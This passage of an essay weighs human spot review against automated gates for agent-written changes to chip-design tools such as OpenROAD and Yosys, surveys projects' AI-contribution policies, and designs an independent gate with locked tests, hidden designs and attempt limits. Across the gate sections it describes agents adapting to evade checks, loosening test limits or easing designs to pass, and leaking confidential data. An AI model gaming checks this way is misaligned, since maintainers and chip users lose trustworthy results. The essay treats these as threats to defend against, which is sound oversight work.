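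*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice that people should review no more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that speed, one reviewer would need about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks, to review the 87,749 lines of C that Yu and Ren's agents wrote for ABC. Few people could do that review. Ghose and colleagues argue for using agents partly because too few senior engineers can reason about codebases as large as OpenROAD's. That shortage also limits how many of the agents' changes people can review.

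### Ten harmful changes in a thousand

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes to a chip tool, and ten of them are harmful, each in a different way. Maintainers read a random 10% of the changes and spot 60% of the faults in what they read. The 60% is an assumption, and it is probably too high for chip tools. For example, a reader is unlikely to notice that an edit will produce a wrong circuit for one design in 100,000.

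On average, the sample includes one of the ten harmful changes, and the maintainers catch it 60% of the time. Spot review therefore stops an average of 0.6 harmful changes and has a 54% chance of stopping none.

Now suppose a gate tests all 1,000 changes and reliably detects seven of the ten kinds of fault. It stops seven harmful changes and lets the other three through. If the agent submits another batch like the first, the same three kinds of fault get through again.

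| Method | Harmful changes stopped, out of 10 | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 10% of the changes | 0.6 on average | Nearly everything, largely by chance |
| Reading all the changes | 6 on average | Whatever the readers overlook |
| Gate that detects seven kinds of fault | 7 | The same three kinds every time |
| The gate, then reading 10% of what passes | About 7.2 on average | Mostly the same three kinds |

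The main problem is how few changes the maintainers read, rather than their skill. Even if they never missed a fault, reading 10% of the changes would stop only one harmful change on average. A gate that detected just one of the ten kinds of fault would stop as many.

But the gate's advantage depends on the faults being spread across all ten kinds. An agent that learns from its rejections may start to produce more faults of the three kinds that the gate can't detect. If all ten harmful changes were of those kinds, the gate would stop none of them, while spot review would still stop 0.6 on average.

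### What a sample can still show

A random sample lets maintainers estimate how many harmful changes are getting through, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose they read 100 of the 1,000 changes and find nothing wrong. If they normally spot 60% of the faults in the changes they read, the full batch could still contain nearly 50 harmful changes, at 95% confidence.

Larger samples are more useful. Suppose the maintainers catch 60% of the harmful changes they read. If they read 1,000 out of 10,000 changes and found six harmful ones, their best estimate would be that 1% of all the changes were harmful, with a plausible range of about 0.4% to 2.2%. To make this estimate, they have to know what share of harmful changes they miss. Someone could measure this by secretly adding changes with known faults to the sample and counting how many the maintainers catch.

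Human review can also show that the gate is missing a rule. Suppose a gate checks only the netlists that an edited version of ABC produces. A maintainer who reads the edit might notice that it also changes the equivalence checker. The project could then add a rule to the gate that rejects any later edit to the checker's files.

In the example above, 30 harmful changes would get past the gate over ten batches. Reading 10% of the changes that pass would catch fewer than two of them on average, but would have an 84% chance of catching at least one. Blocking that one change would be much less useful than also writing a new test based on it, because the gate would then stop eight harmful changes in every later batch instead of seven.

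This only works if the sample is random and the agent cannot predict which changes people will read. Maintainers may also want to read the changes that look riskiest, but they should leave these out of the estimate.

### What chip-tool maintainers ask for

Maintainers of chip tools already get AI-written changes, and some have decided not to review them. YosysHQ's *Interim LLM Policy* asks people, as a general rule, not to submit code generated by a large language model. YosysHQ regards its projects as "critical infrastructure" and wants its engineers and the wider developer community to stay in control of the code and keep a shared understanding of it. It believes that reviewing a person's work helps spread that understanding.

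Every change needs a human author who can explain it, during the review and later. YosysHQ generally allows code written with some AI help, as long as the author is prepared to defend the AI's suggestions as their own choices. It makes occasional exceptions for tasks so simple that different models would write nearly the same code. Someone who finds a bug with an AI model should send a minimal test case that triggers it, and YosysHQ's engineers will write the fix.

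An automated gate would not meet this objection, because an equivalence proof can show that a netlist is correct without helping anyone understand the optimiser. However, the test cases that YosysHQ asks for are what someone building a gate would need.

LibreLane's *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* is mainly about reviewers' time. LibreLane, the software flow used in the AES tutorial, depends mostly on volunteers, who sometimes spent "a good hour" reviewing code they could not merge. They now reject "agentic" submissions and AI-written code that a person has only tidied up. They have learned to recognize such code by signs such as duplicated functions, wordy comments and untested bug fixes that ignore the surrounding code. They may accept mostly human work if the author discloses the AI's part in it.

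LibreLane does not apply this policy to the separate tools it includes, but it reserves the right to replace a tool whose code gets worse. LibreLane users could therefore still receive an agent's changes through a tool such as OpenROAD. OpenROAD does not appear to have announced a policy on AI contributions, although its repository may contain one.

Chip design projects face the same question. In December 2025, Quévremont (2025) added a rule to the guidelines of CVA6, an open-source processor, against AI submissions after pull requests written by Claude Code began to "spam the reviewers". OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has a more permissive policy, *GenAI tools*, which lets contributors submit AI-generated code if they have reviewed it, understand it and take full responsibility for it.

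### LLVM and the wider pattern

The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, lets contributors use any AI tool but requires them to read all the generated code before asking anyone else to. It also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. LLVM's main concern is that AI makes changes easy to write but not to review, which shifts work from contributors to maintainers. The policy calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the change is worth to the project.

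LLVM gives a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a translation validation tool for LLVM's optimisations, as an example of a good contribution. It considers such a proof a strong sign that the change is correct and valuable, but a person must still have read the code. CIRCT, LLVM's circuit-design project, follows the same rules, but its *AI Tool Use Policy* also requires contributors to disclose even minor use of AI.

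*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the rules of 67 open-source projects and communities. Of these, 40 mainly accept AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosure and a responsible human author, 14 mainly prohibit it, and 13 apply the same quality standards to all contributions. LLVM fits the first group. YosysHQ is closest to the second, but its reasons are unusual, because the prohibitions in the study are based largely on doubts about copyright and the origin of the code.

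Yang and colleagues chose projects that already had such rules, so their figures don't show how common the rules are. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched 1,000 popular projects and found AI policies in only 118. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 74% require a person to be involved.

Some projects also ask contributors for evidence. According to Yang and colleagues, contributors to the computer vision library Kornia are expected to paste the output of local tests into every pull request that changes what the code does. This evidence is weaker than a gate because the contributor runs the tests and supplies the output.

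### Teams that merge without reading

Other teams have concluded that people should stop reading the code. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Merging without human review is already normal in many projects. Amplifying, which tracks agents' activity on GitHub, looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents in established projects in July and August 2026 and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them.

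GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, blocks any pull request whose tests don't run a large enough share of the code. When an agent's change is blocked, the agent writes the missing tests without being asked. The maintainers almost never receive broken pull requests any more, but they still get working ones that don't fit their plans for the project.

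AutoGPT's experience is good evidence that a strict gate can improve what agents submit. But the agents write the tests, and the gate measures how many lines those tests run, not whether they check for the right results. People also still have to decide which working changes to accept into the project.

The case for skipping human review is strongest where a team can quickly undo a bad change. He and colleagues found no rise in reverts as human review decreased, but they studied a company that sells an online service and can replace faulty code on its own servers. The maintainers of a chip tool can't take back layouts that its users have already sent to a factory.

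AI review doesn't clearly reduce the load on human reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents who used AI for review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume. They may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded.

Comments from AI reviewers can also be mostly noise. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. People abandoned more of the pull requests in the AI-only group, and much of the AI feedback on the unmerged ones contained little anyone could act on, so the lower merge rate doesn't mean the AI reviewers were stricter.

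### Review at Anthropic and Google

The companies that build the models have the same bottleneck. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's production code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If engineers still spent the same amount of time on review, each line would get about an eighth as much.

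Anthropic responded by adding automated reviewers instead of asking people to read more. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that a team of AI agents reviews nearly every pull request at Anthropic, and that the share of pull requests getting substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the system was introduced. Anthropic sells this system, and a comment may not identify a real fault, so the increase doesn't show how many more bugs the system catches. Cat Wu of Anthropic told O'Reilly that the team tracks bug detection internally, plotting the number of bugs found against the number of agents and how thoroughly they look.

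When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the reviewer may share the author's misunderstandings. The second SkyWater shuttle had a similar problem with shared wire data. An automated review is therefore most useful alongside checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement.

In spring 2026, Google described a more traditional arrangement, in which human developers reviewed the code that AI generated. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated three-quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024. Google did not say how closely developers read it. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes how one Google team's bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

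### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Some companies might respond to an accident by requiring more human approval, as Amazon reportedly did in March 2026 after several outages in its online shop. An internal email by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, outlined a rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, attributes this account to the Financial Times.

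Amazon denied that it required such approval. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code caused none of them. But Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* treats the extra reviews as something Amazon introduced, so it is unclear what engineers there have to do.

Wharton also reports Amazon's explanation that the one AI-related incident happened after an engineer followed bad advice from an AI agent, which had relied on an out-of-date internal wiki. A senior colleague might have recognised the advice as wrong, but only by knowing how the system currently worked, because the code itself may not have looked suspicious.

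## What would an independent gate for a shared design tool need?

OpenROAD already has part of an independent gate. Its servers automatically test proposed changes and compare the results with stored limits on timing, wire length and other measurements. But whoever proposes a change can propose looser limits along with it, and then only an attentive maintainer can stop them. An independent gate would not let the proposer loosen the limits. It would also need unseen designs, repeated runs and a limit on attempts, which OpenROAD's public tests lack.

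### OpenROAD's rules and tests

OpenROAD's contributor guide, *Getting Involved*, warns that maintainers are unlikely to accept a code change without tests. Anyone who claims better quality of results (QoR) should run many tests and make sure the gain is "not design-specific". The guide doesn't specify how many designs to test or what threshold to meet. Contributors must also sign a statement that they have the right to submit the code.

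Each OpenROAD module has its own small tests, and every pull request is automatically checked for style and common coding mistakes, according to OpenROAD's *Developer Guide*. Tests of the complete flow, from RTL to layout, are in OpenROAD-flow-scripts. A pull request there triggers all the public flow tests that finish within three hours, and the full set runs every night on the main version, according to the *CI Guide*. A fault that appears only on a very large design may therefore go unnoticed until after the merge.

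Other tests use the foundries' confidential kits, and only maintainers and project members can see them. *Bridging Academic Open-Source EDA to Real-World Usability* (Rovinski, Ajayi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project first protected this data. The private server could send test results to the public site but accepted no requests from it. It also ran only code from protected branches, which outsiders can't change.

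### How a limit changes

For each test design, OpenROAD keeps a file of limits on measurements at several stages of the flow. One measurement is total negative slack, which adds up the slack of every signal that arrives too late. Many of the limits on total negative slack are below zero, which means the design already misses its timing target and the test only stops it from missing by much more. OpenROAD also provides commands that rewrite the limits when a test fails.

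In January 2026, Martin Povišer proposed leaving the descriptions of standard cells out of a saved synthesis file to make it smaller (OpenROAD's *synth* (2026), pull request 3817). This shouldn't have affected any layout. Yet the total negative slack of ibex, a small processor, was −31.99 ns in one SkyWater library, where the limit was −2.86 ns. Povišer added a label that starts an automatic update, and a bot loosened 22 limits on ten designs. The new limit for ibex was −33.4 ns, slightly looser than the result that had failed.

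A maintainer asked why the change affected QoR at all. Povišer's theory was that an extra command shifts the counters Yosys uses to name objects, so Yosys processes them in a different order and optimises them differently. This is plausible, since renaming the parts of a circuit has altered the results of other tools. But nobody in the discussion tested the theory, and nobody approved the new limit. The proposal conflicted with other changes, and in May a bot marked it as stale without it having been merged. OpenROAD therefore did not adopt −33.4 as a standard, but the proposal shows how easily an author can suggest a new one.

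Running the old version 25 times with the objects named in different orders could test the theory. If ibex sometimes came out near −32 ns, the old limit had come from a lucky run. If it never did, the change probably did some real damage.

Authors can also make the test itself easier. In OpenROAD's *DPL negotiation default algorithm* (2026), Augusto Berndt proposed a new default method for removing overlaps between cells. Berndt lowered the density of a few failing designs, which gives the cells more room. The bot's new limits "were wrong", so Berndt updated them by hand. One commit tightened many limits but loosened one on total negative slack from −1,630 to −13,700 picoseconds. Jaehyun Kim's June draft in *flow* (jhkim-pii, 2026) likewise lowered the density of three designs and updated failing limits. A new algorithm may well need new settings, but a looser limit or an easier design can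 also turn a failure into a pass without improving the tool.

AI already takes part in these updates. A commit in OpenROAD's *Bump OR* (2026) that loosened 13 limits on seven designs lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. One of the changes raised a test's limit on hold violations from zero to 0.002 ns. Kim signed the commit, so a person was responsible for it, but the record doesn't show how closely anyone examined each number.

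Kim reasonably complained that proposals kept conflicting because they edited the same limit files, and that the repeated updates took a lot of effort "without meaningful gain". Under Kim's alternative, contributors would still have to fix functional failures and explain large losses of quality, but the project would waive the other failed limits and update them once for a whole batch of changes. This would save time but make it harder to tell which change in the batch had caused a loss. Rovinski and colleagues built full-flow tests partly because developers had been passing faults to one another like a "hot potato".

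An automatic update can even record a broken run as normal. In one case at OpenROAD, the timing constraints for a small design hadn't been applied, so the regenerated limit file set the expected number of clocks to zero. With no clock, the design couldn't miss a clock target. A developer noticed and restored the old file.

### The parts of the gate

No chip-tool project appears to run a gate with all of the following parts, but most of the parts already work somewhere.

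| Part | What it guards against | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner other than the author | An author who relaxes the rules to get a pass | Partial: foundries certify commercial tools, and OpenROAD's maintainers decide on merges |
| Checking code and test data the agent can't edit | A better score without a better tool | Working: ReviewDSE |
| Unseen designs | Overfitting | Partial: SATLUTION's final test, OpenROAD's confidential kits |
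| Second checker from separate code | A fault that affects the tool and its checker alike | Working for DRC and logic, mostly missing for timing |
| Repeated runs | Noise | Proposal |
| Limit on attempts | A bad change that passes by luck | Proposal |
| Staged release | A fault that reaches everyone at once | Working: OpenROAD |
| Version pinning | An unexpected change in the middle of a project | Working: OpenROAD-flow-scripts |
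| Rollback | A bad change that stays in the tool | Working for code, impossible for finished chips |

### An owner and a locked test set

The owner would keep the limits, test designs and checking programs in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. The gate's server would take only source code from the agent, compile it, and run it with the owner's scripts. An author who thought a limit was wrong would have to propose a change separately, and somebody else would decide. If the OpenROAD Initiative's board owned the gate, for example, Kahng would have to step aside when the board considered AuDoPEDA's diffs.

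Even with the files locked, the checkers may use code that the agent can edit, so the gate should also reject any diff outside an agreed list of files. AuDoPEDA limited its agent to three modules for this purpose. A person would review edits to wire extraction, the timing program or the shared design database.

The owner also needs to test the gate. One way is to keep changes known to be bad, such as past bugs from the project, and run them through the gate after every edit to it. If the timing constraints stopped loading, a change written to slow a path would pass, and the owner would know the gate was broken.

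### Designs the agent hasn't seen

OpenROAD's public tests would add little to AuDoPEDA's evidence. The 2020 test suite had 15 designs, ranging from 250 to 852,000 cells, including aes, ibex, jpeg, the front end of the BlackParrot processor, Ariane and SweRV. AuDoPEDA's wirelength experiment used those six circuits or versions of them, so an agent that had overfitted to the experiment's designs would probably also do well on OpenROAD's tests.

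ReviewDSE has a somewhat better arrangement, in which Zheng and colleagues prepared their agents on one set of designs and measured the results on another. But the two sets share circuit families. For example, the agents prepared on a very dense JPEG layout and later worked on other JPEG layouts. A gate for a shared tool would also need test circuits from other families.

The hidden designs would have to be new or confidential, because a language model may have learned the public ones in training. The gate should report only pass or fail on them, but even these results reveal some information about the designs over time. The owner should therefore periodically move old hidden designs into the public suite and replace them. OpenROAD already adds designs from shared manufacturing runs to its tests, and it could keep some future ones hidden for a year before adding them.

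### A second checker

Independent checks already exist for geometry, since KLayout or Magic can run DRC on a layout that OpenROAD produced. There is also a precedent for logic. An equivalence checker called Kepler reported failures on the BlackParrot front end, which the developers traced to OpenROAD. After OpenROAD removed some buffers, two wires could end up with clashing names, and it then wrote out a netlist in which more than one source drove the same wire. The fix came in OpenROAD's pull request with the Claude co-author.

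Timing is harder to check independently. The gate could use an unmodified copy of OpenROAD's extraction and timing programs, but the copy would keep their existing errors. A commercial timing program would be more independent. OpenTitan, the open-source security chip project, already runs commercial tools on proposed changes. It keeps their setup in a private repository and publishes only whether each test passed.

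### Repeated runs and a limit on attempts

The gate would run the old and new versions several times on each design, with small, irrelevant differences in the input, and compare the averages. This would also solve much of the trouble with stored limits, because a harmless change such as Povišer's would shift individual runs but not the average, so nobody would need to loosen the limits. The owner should set limits from averages too, because the next harmless change will break a limit that was tightened after a lucky run.

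Small losses could still add up over many releases, so the gate should also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the release from a year earlier.

The limit on attempts would apply only to the hidden designs. An agent could try thousands of ideas on its own copy of the tool and the public designs, then submit, say, five changes a month, or 60 a year. If all 60 were bad and the gate wrongly accepted one bad change in 1,000, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 6%, compared with 63% for 1,000 submissions. The limit has to apply to the person or company that runs the agents rather than to each account, because anyone can open more accounts.

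### Release, pinning and rollback

In 2020, OpenROAD's flow already had a staged release. Developers' changes went through small tests first and then, usually at night, into a staging version for the full test suite. Only versions that passed became the public master. New methods can also be introduced in stages. Berndt's proposal would take a method that users could already turn on, make it the default, and keep the old method as an option.

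Agents' changes could also go through a trial release, which volunteers would run on their finished designs for a month or two before everyone else got it. Those designs would be another unseen test set, and the volunteers wouldn't have to show them to anyone. The delay would do other users little harm if the change only improved quality.

Pinning means freezing a tool at one exact version. OpenROAD-flow-scripts pins OpenROAD, and a bot proposes newer versions in separate pull requests, as an October 2025 record on ecosyste.ms shows. A design team can do the same, but it should also pin Yosys and the scripts, because Povišer's change altered the layouts without touching OpenROAD.

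Developers can undo a change to a tool's source code, as one participant in the discussion of Povišer's change pointed out: "We can always go back." AuDoPEDA automatically undoes any edit that fails one of its gates. But undoing a change doesn't repair finished layouts, so the gate's owner should keep a public list of the versions that contained each withdrawn change. A team could then check whether its chip is affected before tape-out.

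### One change, two acceptance rules

Even a perfectly secure gate needs a rule for deciding which results are good enough. AuDoPEDA's wirelength diff shortened the wires by 2.1% on average over twelve designs, but lengthened them by 1.94% in bp_fe. It would pass a rule that requires only an average improvement, but fail one that forbids longer wires in any design.

| Rule | Result | Deciding figure |
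|---|---|---|
| Wires must be at least 1% shorter on average | Accept | −2.1% on average |
| No design's wires may become more than 1% longer | Reject | +1.94% for bp_fe |

Both rules are sensible. Judging by the average favours the typical user but lets a few lose out. The limit for each design protects a team whose chip resembles bp_fe but denies most other teams an improvement. Raising that limit from 1% to 2% would reverse the decision with no change to the code. More computing can make the twelve figures more accurate without settling how much one user's loss should count against another's gain.

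Noise matters more under the stricter rule. Suppose a diff really shortens the wires by 2.1% in every design, and OpenROAD is about as noisy as the commercial tools that Chan and colleagues tested. With one run of each version, at least one of the twelve designs would appear to get more than 1% worse about half the time, and the gate would then reject a change that helps every design. With 25 runs of each version, this would almost never happen. Repeated runs would also show whether the 1.94% for bp_fe is noise.

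As a compromise, the project could accept the new method but leave it off by default, since AuDoPEDA's agent added it as an optional mode. Nobody's layout would get worse unless they turned it on. The project could then apply the average rule to new options and the stricter rule to new defaults.

Trading one kind of quality for another requires a similar choice. Zheng and colleagues used a formula for ReviewDSE in which a placement program that takes twice as long has to shorten the wires by one more percentage point to break even. A student with one small chip might accept the longer wait for a smaller improvement, but a company that runs the tool thousands of times to compare designs might not. Whoever owns the gate should choose these numbers before seeing an agent's results, or they will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the answer they prefer.

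### What it would cost

The full test suite took about 12 hours in 2020, even with the designs running in parallel, and the small tests took less than half an hour. On the same machines, running the full suite once for each of 1,000 changes would take about 500 days, and running only the small tests would take less than three weeks.

Limiting how many changes agents can submit keeps the cost manageable. Suppose they submit five a month, and the gate runs the full suite six times on each change and six times on the old version. Those 36 runs would take 18 days of each month. Six runs per version would be enough to recognise a gain of about 2%, but a gain of 1% would need about 25, and then the same machines could handle only one change a month. Adding machines would finish the runs sooner but wouldn't reduce their total cost.

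Protecting confidential designs is a harder problem than providing computing time. An agent's diff is a program, and a malicious or careless one could copy a foundry's secret data into a log file. This is why OpenROAD's private server ran only trusted code. If a person had to read every diff before the private tests, human review would again limit how many changes the gate could handle. The gate could instead run the code on a machine with no network connection, release only a single pass-or-fail result and then erase everything. OpenTitan already deletes its test environments after each job. But OpenTitan's licences for some commercial tools don't allow it to test arbitrary code, so a gate that used such tools would also need the vendor's permission.

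A foundry could also run the private checks itself. It would compile the modified tool, test it on its own design kit and report whether the tool passed, much as it does when it certifies a commercial tool. Its data would stay in-house. But foundries have little reason to do this for free, particularly for a tool that competes with their commercial partners' products.

Someone also has to pay for the public part. DARPA funded OpenROAD's early work. At OpenTitan, GitHub supplies some test machines for free, and lowRISC, which runs the project's servers, provides the rest. For an agent gate, it is probably fairest to charge whoever runs the agents, since they cause the extra load and already pay for the models. The fee should be the same whether a change passes or fails, so that the owner has no financial reason to accept it. Students and volunteers who submit a few changes of their own could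 keep using the existing tests for free.

The owner's time may cost more than the machines. Povišer's small change affected 22 limits, and a careful person would have had to check each one. Repeated runs would remove many of these false alarms, but somebody would still have to maintain the test designs, investigate failures and answer authors who disagree with a verdict.

### Decisions for people

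People have to approve changes to the gate. An agent can report that a limit seems wrong or propose a new test, but it should not decide on either, because a looser limit would make its own work easier. People also have to approve adding or removing test designs. If the project dropped bp_fe from the suite, the wirelength diff would pass the stricter rule.

Exceptions need a person too, because a gate can reject a change that users need. Suppose OpenROAD's timing calculation leaves out part of a delay, and someone corrects it. Every design will then appear slower, and many will break their limits, even though the new code is more accurate. Someone who understands the correction has to let it through and then approve new limits. The owner should record the exception like a waiver, but with an end date, so that an exception for one release doesn't become permanent.

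Finally, maintainers have to decide whether they want a feature at all. Some chip-tool projects refuse most AI-written code however well it performs. Others may accept it but object to a particular change, for example because it relies on undocumented behaviour in another program, as Povišer's did. Even an optional mode adds code that maintainers have to test and repair. If OpenROAD accepted every mode that helped a few designs, it could soon have dozens of placement methods to maintain.
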